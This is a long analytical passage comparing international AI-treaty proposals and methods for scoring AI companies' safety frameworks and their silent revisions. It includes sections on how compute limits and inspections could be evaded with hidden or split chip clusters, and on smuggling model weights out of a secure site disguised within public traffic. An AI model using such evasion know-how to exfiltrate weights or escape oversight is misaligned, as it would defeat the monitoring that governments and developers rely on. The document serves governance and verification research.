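Suppose a company wants to train a new model on 1,600 H100s for five days. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their maximum speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. At the same speed, 1,600 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 7.3 days, or about 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP in five. A run of that size would be legal under their plan but would need approval.

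The company's government would report the training run in advance, with an estimate of its size, and give the technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Training could start only if both countries' inspectors approved in writing, and the technical body could still pause it if the model showed worrying abilities.

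If the company trained for eight days instead of five, it would reach 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and break the ban. Five days of further training on a model that predates the agreement would also break the ban, because the limit for such training is only 10²³ FLOP.

Small-scale cheating would be slow, since 16 undeclared H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Splitting the 1,600 chips into a hundred sets of 16 wouldn't make them legal, because the draft counts chips that are networked to work together as one cluster. But inspectors would have to find the network first, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to detect.

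### Inspections and breaches

The technical body could monitor declared facilities with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. It could also rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If it couldn't verify what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to switch the cluster off.

Any member could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and could face up to 20 of these inspections a year. But each inspection would need the consensus of an Executive Council that initially includes only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

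A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. These decisions also need consensus, so the United States and China could each veto any measure against itself.

They couldn't veto what the draft calls Protective Actions. A member with "credible evidence" that someone was working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. These actions are meant as a last resort. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other members agree not to retaliate. The formal process might therefore not resolve a dispute between the two leading powers, and the main deterrent would be the threat of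 force. Each would at least have good information before deciding whether to act, because the technical body must give both of them everything it collects.

The withdrawal clause has the usual arms control wording about extraordinary events and supreme interests. It also requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large clusters. A country leaving to build superintelligence would presumably refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

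### What Plan A would make visible

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". The plan describes a successful deal year by year and leaves most of the technical detail to supplements. According to a reader's *Executive summary*, countries first declare their computing infrastructure, then pause all new training, negotiate, and resume training under a system called total research transparency.

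In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains the plan's first step. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones, using sales records and the huge power consumption of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips would go to data centres that both countries audit.

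The *ai 2040 transparency plan*, one of the supplements, describes the next step. Companies could train models only in special research data centres, while other data centres would run approved models for customers. American and Chinese auditors would make sure that each company logged its research activity in two internal databases, and a third database would be open to everyone:

- The opaque database holds model weights, some training data and a few other secrets. Nobody can view it directly, including the company's own staff.
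- The internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write out. Only researchers inside the secure site have direct access.
- The public database records everything that enters or leaves the site, including what researchers do there.

Suppose an engineer at a rival company suspects that someone is using a banned training method. She could ask an AI to search the internal database and write a report, which would appear in the public database. She could also buy computing time at the site and run her own experiments on a partly trained model.

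To protect the weights, the plan limits outgoing data to about 1 megabyte per second. The limit alone wouldn't be enough, because a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter is a million megabytes, which a thief using the whole connection could take in 12 days. But all outgoing data is public, so the thief would have to hide the weights in other traffic. If the hidden weights made up 1% of the traffic, the theft would take about three years. Alexander writes that it would take decades, which would require a bigger model or a smaller hidden share.

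The plan would protect customers' privacy less than it protects model weights. According to the critical post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan guarantees that people's AI use goes unrecorded only when they use older models, which can run on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. It allows up to 100 billion H100-equivalents without that guarantee. The critic fears that governments could read almost everything people do with AI. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of AI use went unrecorded.

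### How people would notice a violation

In *total research transparency would be nice*, a METR staff member writes that total transparency would make compliance "almost trivial to verify", but calls the proposal a very tall order. A company that tried a banned training run at a research site would leave logs. Government auditors might miss the run, but the company couldn't predict what rivals, academics and the public would look for. By contrast, for its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had to send companies specific questions and wait for official answers, which the companies could redact. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

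The logs wouldn't cover the 1.5% of chips that governments failed to find. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. So for hidden chips, Plan A relies more on a violation being slow than on anyone noticing it.

The plan would put each side's newest computers on territory that the other could reach, so that each could destroy much of the other's computing power if the deal broke down. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine. A government that abandoned the deal to race ahead would risk losing the computers it needed to do so. The critic objects that experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project was dangerous, whereas radar can show when a country has launched missiles. A country might also destroy the computers for unrelated reasons, for example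 because its own economy depended on them less.

### Rules and events

The MIRI draft consists mostly of rules, but it leaves some important details to unwritten annexes, including how to monitor an approved training run and exactly what counts as an AI chip. Plan A has fairly precise rules for what companies must log, who can see it and how much data can leave a site, but no comparable rules for how governments would decide what to ban.

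In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Its research is public, so experts around the world notice at once. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they "bargain and threaten", and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

Transparency would have shown everyone what the company was doing, but not whether it had broken a rule, because no rule existed yet. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could check whether the method was on the approved list, but nobody has written that list either. The Plan A author who answered the critic said the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. The author argued that even handling disputes case by case would be a big improvement on the present.

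### Hidden progress and leaked secrets

Limits on computation can't stop researchers from finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take a 27th as much in three years, and 16 undeclared H100s could train it in 27 days instead of two years. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* also argues that total training computation is too coarse a measure to rule out secret development.

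Scher and colleagues would ban research into better general-purpose methods and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside high-risk organisations. They estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough that tracking many of them is feasible. But they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers might escape notice.

The draft by Scher and colleagues also focuses on stopping new training and lets people keep running existing models, which as of August 2025 didn't seem able to advance AI research much. That assumption is weaker now that METR estimates AI is helping Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast. Inspectors might have to monitor what people use existing models for, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive.

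Plan A would make new methods visible, but regulators would still have to act on what they saw. A commenter on the announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a vague account of a new technique, and rivals copying the technique while an American agency with 200 staff was still asking questions. The AI Futures Project hopes to get most progress from bigger training runs and to hold back new algorithms. In *additional research for plan a*, it accepts that a version of the plan that limited computing power instead would be easier to enforce.

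Publishing the research would also help secret projects. The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. It puts the figure at 47% if auditors published redacted reports instead, and 14% if researchers couldn't leave the site. It accepts the 67% leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects, which would have few chips. This is reasonable if algorithms improve slowly. But if a leaked method made training 100 times as efficient, the hidden 1.5% of chips could do more than all the world's chips could with the old method.

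The MIRI draft would expose less information because its inspectors couldn't take data or storage devices away, though they could remember what they had read. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, proposes a system in which confidential data would never leave the facility, even in encrypted form. It is still an untested design, put forward for others to criticise.

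### No government has agreed

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines between the American and Chinese governments and sharing the locations of large data centres. The technology may be a smaller obstacle, since *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

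According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Plan A's authors individually give it a 3 to 15% chance of happening. They also estimate a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario can't stress-test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Alexander answers that governments may want a plan in a crisis, and somebody should have one ready. That is a good reason to write Plan A, but it doesn't show that China or the United States would accept it.

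Both plans describe measures that the organisations publishing them can't carry out themselves. MIRI can't send inspectors into a Chinese data centre, and the AI Futures Project can't open Google's research logs. If OpenAI trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, it would exceed MIRI's limit a hundredfold without breaking a promise. Anthropic's goal of making "a strong majority" of its security improvements is much vaguer, but Anthropic set that goal for itself and could fail to meet it.

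In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the MIRI draft is precise and delegates some authority to a technical body, but it creates no obligation. Governments could create one by signing it.

### The five questions

The table treats each plan as if governments had adopted it.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Member governments, led by the United States and China | The American and Chinese governments, and the companies they regulate |
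| What do they do? | Keep training runs within the limits and register large clusters | Log AI research in audited data centres and open most of it to the public |
| By when? | Register within 120 days, and report each run above 10²² FLOP before it starts | Dates in a story, with logging once training resumes |
| What could an outsider see? | Inspectors see code, data and chips, while the public sees what the technical body releases | Almost all research at declared sites, but not the weights or hidden chips |
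| What follows from failure? | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or force | Bargaining between governments, and possibly the destruction of computers |

If governments signed the MIRI draft, registering clusters would be a checkable commitment, although the public would have to trust the inspectors. Plan A would let people examine the research themselves, but they couldn't call a training method a violation until governments had agreed to ban it.

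## Scoring what companies promise and what they do

The five questions test one promise at a time. To compare whole companies, researchers have to combine many such judgements into a score. Some score the documents that contain the promises, and others score the evidence of what the companies did afterwards.

### Sixty-five criteria for twelve frameworks

The most detailed scoring of the promises comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, or 780 scores in all. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted parts:

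- risk identification, or how a company finds out what could go wrong;
- risk analysis and evaluation, or how much risk it accepts and which measurements make it act;
- risk treatment, or its safeguards and how it monitors them;
- risk governance, or who decides and who checks the decisions.

Each criterion is scored 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the criterion, 50% if it covers it in decent detail but with important gaps, and 100% if nothing is missing. For example, Anthropic got 100% for saying how often it would test its models, because it set the interval in both time and computing power. Seven companies got 10% or less on that criterion. Discretionary language lowers the score, so "we may consider" earns less than "we will".

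One researcher initially scored three parts and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so a company can dispute any of the 780 scores. But only one person initially scored each criterion, so there is no figure for how often independent scorers would have agreed. Coggins and colleagues' grading of OpenAI's clauses has the same gap.

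| Part | Highest company score | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 51% |

OpenAI came a close second overall with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

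### The peer ceiling

The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that copies the best promise any company has made on each criterion. Suppose there are only two companies and two equally weighted criteria:

| | External audits | Risk tolerance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Company B | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Peer ceiling | 90% | 50% | 70% |

Neither company scores 70%, but a third company could by copying A's promise on audits and B's on risk tolerance. In the real study, a company that combined the best existing promises in this way would score 51%, almost three times the median. A company that calls one of these promises impractical therefore has to explain why a competitor could make it.

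There are reasons to treat the ceiling with caution. A promise that suits one company may burden another. Taking the highest score on each criterion also picks up any scores that were too high by mistake. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 got 90% for its risk committee, its external audits and its security targets, so the ceiling partly reflects promises that SaferAI may have suggested.

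The ceiling for risk analysis also looks too low. It is 28%, the same as OpenAI's own score, though the paper gives it as 30% in one place. But on one risk analysis criterion, the level of security required at each threshold, G42 scored 90% and OpenAI 10%, so a company that combined the best of both should beat OpenAI. If the true figure were 40%, the overall ceiling would rise only slightly, to 54%. However, Stelling and colleagues take the low ceiling for risk analysis as a sign that the industry lacks good methods for analysing risk, and that conclusion is now less secure.

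### How much risk, and who decides

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept. The researchers want companies to express it as a probability and a severity of harm. Meta scored highest on this, with only 22%, because it described the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI put numbers on the severity of harm from misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage), and OpenAI's definition of severe harm is also partly numerical. But neither company said what probability of such harm it would accept.

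A company that states no probability can call almost any level of risk acceptable. If a company promised to accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a thousand deaths, and its own analysts then put the chance at 1 in 1,000, it would have to change something or break the promise. Such estimates would be very uncertain, and a company could choose flattering assumptions, but outsiders could criticise those assumptions. None of the companies set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse either, such as allowing at most 1% of jailbreak attempts to succeed.

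Governance has the widest gap between the median and the ceiling, which is a little surprising because a company can appoint a risk officer or hire an auditor without a scientific breakthrough. Nine companies scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic, with its Responsible Scaling Officer, scored well. Seven scored 0% on internal audit. All twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

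Some of these scores are already out of date. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, before Anthropic published version 3.0. Anthropic's 34% therefore includes credit for a promise to pause training that the company has since dropped. Anthropic would probably score higher on outside evaluators now, because its current policy lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information. The passages Stelling and colleagues quote from Google's framework match version 3.0, which Google replaced in April 2026.

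### Detail earns marks

The researchers warn that they score whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. OpenAI got 90% for having an advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group, although the chief executive can decide without it. OpenAI lost marks for this only under a separate criterion, on whether anyone can challenge management. A company could also score well for setting a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model.

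Amazon scored 74% for its measures against model theft, while Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40%. Amazon scored higher largely because it spent nearly three pages describing its security and named its encryption standards. That detail makes its promises easier to check, but it doesn't show that Amazon protects its models better.

The scores don't always show the penalty for discretionary language. Four companies share the top score of 50% on halting development when safeguards fall short. They appear to include OpenAI, which wrote that it would "halt further development", and xAI, which wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. OpenAI lost marks for not covering models it had already released, which might explain the tie. A reader who saw only the two scores would still think the promises were equally firm.

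The benchmark is also aspirational. Nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. So a score of 34% doesn't mean falling short of a standard that others have met, and the comparisons between companies are more informative than the distance from 100%.

A framework score can't show whether a company does what it promised. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card.

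### Scoring conduct

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to measure whether companies had kept earlier promises. Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments cover testing, information sharing, the security of model weights, rewards for reporting weaknesses, labels for AI-made images and sound, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI to address society's greatest challenges.

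The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave them 480 scores for the 16 companies. They used only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024, and left out leaks and press reports. They searched for the companies' publications by hand and with an AI search tool.

The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The weakest area was model-weight security, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

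These averages vary slightly within the published paper, whose results section gives 53.3% overall and 22.9% for model-weight security. Wang and colleagues' preprint rounds the overall figure to 53%. The individual company scores for security support an average of 17%, or 8 points out of 48. Three companies earned two of the three available points each, eleven earned none, and the other two apparently earned one each.

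This 54% and SaferAI's median of 18% are based on different standards, so comparing them doesn't show that companies behave better than they promise. Wang and colleagues would give 100% to any company that showed it had kept all its promises to the White House. A company would get 100% from SaferAI only if it promised nearly everything that a mature high-risk industry does.

Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed 75.6% of the time. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half the items, so this is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The coders who judged whether political parties had kept their pledges agreed 93% of the time. Both groups worked from evidence that someone had already collected, so missing files don't easily explain the difference. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments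 and the uneven detail in what companies publish. Thomson and colleagues had excluded any pledge too vague to test, but the White House scorers had to score everything.

### When the scorer has to write the test

In the seventh commitment, for example, companies promise in general terms to empower their trust and safety teams, which handle abuse of their products. They also promise to further safety research and privacy, protect children and manage AI's risks. The commitment doesn't define what counts as empowering a team, so the researchers had to decide.

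They gave a company the point if it identified such a team and published evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection got the point, and OpenAI, the top scorer, did not.

Another reasonable researcher might have asked only whether the team existed. Each point adds 3.3 percentage points to a company's score, so passing that easier test would have raised OpenAI's score to 86.7%. If all fourteen companies that failed had passed, the overall average would have risen by about 3 percentage points.

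The test for protecting children was much more lenient. Meta passed because it works with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Wang and colleagues note that the end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms also prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there, but they credited companies for constructive steps even if other conduct worked against the same goal. A stricter scorer could have weighed the encryption against the partnerships and failed Meta, and nothing in the commitment would have shown which score was right.

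Companies also decide for themselves what counts as keeping a commitment. Meta claimed to have kept its commitment to share information by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits. The researchers gave it credit for public reporting but not for information sharing, which they took to mean telling other companies or governments something that wasn't already public. Salesforce credited itself for a programme that rewards people who report security weaknesses, but got no point because it didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems.

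Wang and colleagues conclude that commitments should specify both the goal and the evidence that would show it has been met. For the seventh commitment, a company could promise that its trust and safety team can block a product launch, and could publish the number of times the team has done so.

### Silence counts as failure

A score of 0 in the White House study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company had kept its promise. The company may have broken the promise, or kept it and said nothing. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish proof.

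This matters most for model-weight security, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. The average of 17% shows that companies disclosed very little about their security, not that their security was poor. But the need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the low scores, since each of the three security points was earned by at least one company. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had a programme to detect insider threats, which would give a thief almost no help.

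The scoring gives companies points for commitments that don't apply to them. The average for labelling AI-made images and sound was 92.2%, partly because half the companies made no models that generate them. Among the eight that did, the average was 83.9%. A company could also lose points for a commitment it had kept in private.

A point doesn't show that the promise changed what the company did, either. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had good commercial reasons to do so. To find out what the commitments achieved, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to make this clear.

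### Why Meta beats Google DeepMind on one list

Scorers also disagree about which companies are ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. It looks at much more than frameworks, as does AI Lab Watch, a website on which Zach Stein-Perlman scored AI companies. Stelling and colleagues quote AI Lab Watch's scores beside their own.

| Scorer | What the score covers | Meta | Google DeepMind |
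|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Safety frameworks | 21% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch | Many safety practices | 5% | 20% |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | 37 indicators in six areas | D+ | C |
| Future of Life Institute, frameworks only | Four of those indicators | C- | C |

SaferAI's researchers attribute the difference to what each scorer counts. They looked only at written commitments, and Meta's were more explicit about how disasters might unfold and how it would monitor released models. The other two scorers also credit work such as safety research and model cards, and Google DeepMind publishes a lot of safety research.

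That explains most of the gap with AI Lab Watch. It doesn't explain the last row of the table, where the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind ahead on frameworks alone. The Institute's four indicators have the same names as SaferAI's four parts, but the timing and method differ. The Institute collected evidence until June 2026, after Google had revised its framework. Seven experts graded each company from A to F, weighting the indicators as they thought right, and their grades were averaged. The Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement among the experts or a mixture of Bs and Ds.

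Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking also depends on weighting the four parts equally. Meta did better on identification, analysis and governance, but Google DeepMind scored 27% on risk treatment against Meta's 20%. If treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.6% to 21%. No weighting is obviously correct, so it is fairest to treat the two as tied.

Discretionary language is hard to score consistently. SaferAI's researchers cite "may be updated if deemed necessary" as an example of wording that holds Google DeepMind back. But the phrase comes from a sentence about safety cases and safeguards that earned the company 75%, the highest score of any company, for monitoring whether its safeguards still work. Google DeepMind had addressed a subject that most companies ignored but committed itself to little, and a single score has to reflect both.

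### Grades for controlling AGI

The index has one area, existential safety, that the other two studies lack. It covers a company's strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control, its internal monitoring, its own safety research and its support for outside research. In the July 2026 edition, this was the weakest area across the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies got an F.

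The reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate", according to the Future of Life Institute. They doubted that interpretability or reading a model's written reasoning would be enough, because "detection is not prevention". That is true, but detection can lead to prevention if a company has promised to stop a model when an alarm goes off and keeps that promise.

The evidence sheet for the previous edition, from December 2025, is more specific. The Future of Life Institute found "no explicit strategy" explaining how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would ensure that AGI stayed under control or aligned. It also found no quantitative safety plan, meaning one that sets a limit on the probability of losing control, at any of the eight companies it then covered.

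The finding on strategy is harsh on Google DeepMind, because the same sheet summarises the company's long technical plan, which sets out two lines of defence against a misaligned model. But Shah and colleagues themselves called the plan a roadmap and not a solution, so it doesn't fully explain how Google would *ensure* control. The finding on quantitative plans is easier to defend, because anyone could refute it by pointing to a number in a plan.

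Elsewhere, the sheet lists pausing development or deployment among Google's commitments under version 2.0 of its framework, but Google wrote only that its response "may involve" a hold. The experts who relied on this summary would have given Google credit for a firmer promise than it had made.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support a slowdown or pause if other leading developers joined in. The Future of Life Institute objected that these proposals left their main terms undefined, including what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. A scorer could credit a company for the announcement but couldn't yet say what would break the promise. The July grades cover evidence only up to 3 June, so they don't reflect the work of evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI since then.

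### No common scale for plans and checklists

All these researchers scored companies, not the checklists that outsiders write. The same is true of the earlier assessments that Stelling and colleagues list. No study appears to have scored company plans and outside checklists with the same instrument. The impression that outsiders are more precise therefore rests on examples, and a critic could pick others. Stein-Perlman, for instance, gave a price for extreme security but also gave companies the vague advice to "do great risk assessment".

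Neither existing method would work for this without changes. A short checklist about security would get 0% on most of SaferAI's 65 criteria, because it isn't meant to cover governance or risk tolerance. The White House method scores conduct, but a checklist doesn't commit its writer to do anything.

A fair comparison would have to score each statement separately. Coders would first mark every statement in a document that calls for an action, as Thomson and colleagues did with manifestos, and would probably disagree more at this step than at any other. They would then mark, yes or no, whether each statement clearly answers the first four of the five questions. For a recommendation, they would have to imagine that a particular company had adopted it. They would record separately whether the statement binds anyone, because otherwise every checklist would fail however it was worded.

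The coders would also have to choose between counts and shares. Suppose a company's framework has 40 such statements, 10 of which pass all four questions, and a checklist has 12, of which 6 pass. The checklist has the higher share, 50% to 25%, but the company has made more checkable promises, and they are about itself. The company could also match the checklist's share by deleting 20 vague statements, without promising anything new. Reporting both figures would make such deletions easy to spot.

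At least two people should score every statement independently, then publish how often they agreed and how much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Ideally they wouldn't know who wrote each statement, because a scorer who distrusts OpenAI might read its "may" less charitably than Stein-Perlman's "e.g." Someone would have to replace company names and terms that reveal the author, such as "ASL-3", before scoring began. The researchers would also have to choose a date and score the versions in force that day, since several of these documents changed more than once in 2026.

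Finally, the scorers would need to rate separately how much each statement matters. Without that rating, a promise to publish a report every six months would count as much as a promise to stop training a dangerous model, and a company could get a high score by being exact about small things.

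## Measuring how promises change between versions

A score describes a framework on one day, but companies keep rewriting their frameworks. Google DeepMind and xAI revised theirs while Stelling and colleagues were still scoring them. The researchers warned that without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted a promise or weakened it. Zhu, of the University of Oxford, measured what share of the changes to a company's promises a reader could learn about from the company's own account of the revision. The study, *Silent Revision*, was released in September 2026 and partly recoded by November.

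Zhu covered the same twelve developers as METR's list. Seven of them had published more than one version, for a total of nineteen revisions. Zhu compared twelve of the revisions clause by clause. For another five, Anthropic had published marked-up copies showing every edit. Zhu didn't trace the remaining two, one of which was Google's first revision, so the figures omit the first weakening of Google's language on pausing.

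### How Zhu coded a promise

Zhu counted a sentence as a commitment if the company was its subject and it stated what the company will, aims to or may do, or what it already does as a practice. Zhu left out definitions, descriptions of risk, other people's duties and reports of past tests. This definition is much broader than Thomson and colleagues' definition of an election pledge. It includes "We may consider an audit", although no evidence could show that a company had broken that commitment. Zhu needed to count both "will" and "may" sentences to catch promises that weaken from one to the other.

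The strength of a commitment has four levels:

1. "must", "will", "commit to", or a present-tense description of what the company does
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

The coder then looks in the later version for the passage on the same subject, even if the company has moved or reworded it. The coder marks the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. A relocated commitment now appears only in a companion document or a list of recommendations. Anything in the later version without a counterpart in the earlier one counts as added. If a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu coded it as weakened and flagged it.

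A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, how much the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Rewording a commitment at the same strength isn't material, and neither is changing an example. On a strict reading of that rule, Google's removal of "e.g. 2x" from its AI R&D threshold wouldn't be material by itself, but Google also removed the baseline years.

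The last step is to ask whether someone who read only the company's account would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

| Revision | Change | What the company wrote about it | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | A model at the "high" risk threshold goes from "Do not release" to release with strong enough mitigations | That the measure was now "Deploy with mitigations" | Announced |
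| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discusses improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six | That it was "adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Replaces a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation | Nothing, in a log of twelve items | Silent |
| xAI, June 2026 | Replaces a numerical limit on how often a model is dishonest in a test with general criteria | No account of the revision | No account |

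### One clause, step by step

In the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from February 2025, Microsoft wrote, "Every six months, we will have an explicit discussion" of how to improve the framework. In the February 2026 version, the sentence begins "At least every twelve months" and is otherwise the same.

The sentence is a commitment at the top level of strength because its subject is Microsoft and its verb is "will". Its counterpart in the other version is easy to find. The obligation is equally strong in both versions, but Microsoft now has to hold the discussion only half as often. This change in timing is material and weakens the commitment.

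Microsoft's change log has the line "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Readers can tell from this that the timing changed, but not whether the discussions became more or less frequent. They might well guess that new laws had made Microsoft review its framework more often. Zhu coded the change as partly announced.

The end of the same paragraph is harder to code. In 2025 Microsoft wrote that, "where appropriate", it would publish updates at the same time as it adopted them. It now promises to publish all material revisions within 30 days and says it "may" publish them immediately. The new version adds a deadline but changes "will" to "may". Under Zhu's rule for mixed changes this could count as a weakening, though many readers would see the paragraph as an improvement. Microsoft's log has only a general line about "other edits and additions", which doesn't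 count as an announcement.

### The strict and lenient rates

Eight of the twelve traced revisions came with an account, and they contained 392 material changes. Companies announced 140 of these, partly announced 134 and said nothing identifiable about 118. Zhu calculated two rates:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

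Companies partly announced 34% of changes, which accounts for the gap between the two rates. Microsoft's revision had the highest rates of the eight, 86% strict and 62% lenient. Microsoft announced 3 of its 21 material changes, partly announced 5 and did not announce the other 13.

The other four revisions were all xAI's. Zhu left them out of the rates because there was no account of the changes to compare with the text, so xAI, the company that explained least, has no score. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

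Companies can also change a document without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but in early 2025 Meta narrowed its framework this way, excluding models that only match the most capable existing ones.

Zhu's figures depend on how finely a coder divides the text. If a company rewrites one section and announces the main change, a coder who finds four commitments there may record three silent changes. Zhu therefore recalculated the rates by section, counting a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. This method favors the companies and lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

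It also isn't clear whether 64% is unusually high, because nobody has used this method to measure how fully companies describe revisions to privacy policies or aviation safety manuals.

### Which way the promises moved

Across all twelve traced revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of these changes (75%), companies weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. This share doesn't depend much on the rule for mixed changes or on any one company. It falls to 70% when mixed changes are left out, and ranges from 67% to 78% when each company is dropped in turn.

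But the 75% leaves out new commitments, and companies added more than 170, including 57 in Meta's 2026 revision. Including additions, 230 of 480 material changes, or 48%, loosened a promise. So the study doesn't show that frameworks are mostly shrinking. A typical revision loosens many old promises and adds new ones. The count doesn't show which matter more, because it gives Anthropic's promise to pause training the same weight as the timing of Microsoft's discussions.

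Companies were also less open about the promises they loosened.

| Type of change | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated (187) | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened (54) | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Added (151) | 38% | 35% | 27% |

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions, which would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time if each revision were equally likely to go either way. Some of those seven differences are small. In Anthropic's version 3.0, 77% of weakenings were silent, compared with 75% of strengthenings, and there were only four strengthenings.

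On the lenient reading, the gap narrows to 33% versus 30%. Companies were about as likely to leave out a weakening entirely as a strengthening. They more often named the subject of a weakening without making clear that the promise had become weaker, as Microsoft did with "adjusting".

Zhu doesn't claim that companies do this deliberately. The people who write change logs may just be proud of the new measures they worked on, but the effect on readers who rely on the log is the same.

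### Marked-up copies and long explanations

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was by far the longest of the eight, at over 14,000 words, yet it fully announced only 28 of the 86 material changes. Google described version 3.1 of its framework in 358 words and announced 14 of 27. Anthropic explained at length why it had removed its promise to pause, but it did not say that it had also dropped a promise from version 2.2 to keep a list of capabilities that needed investigation and might require stronger safeguards.

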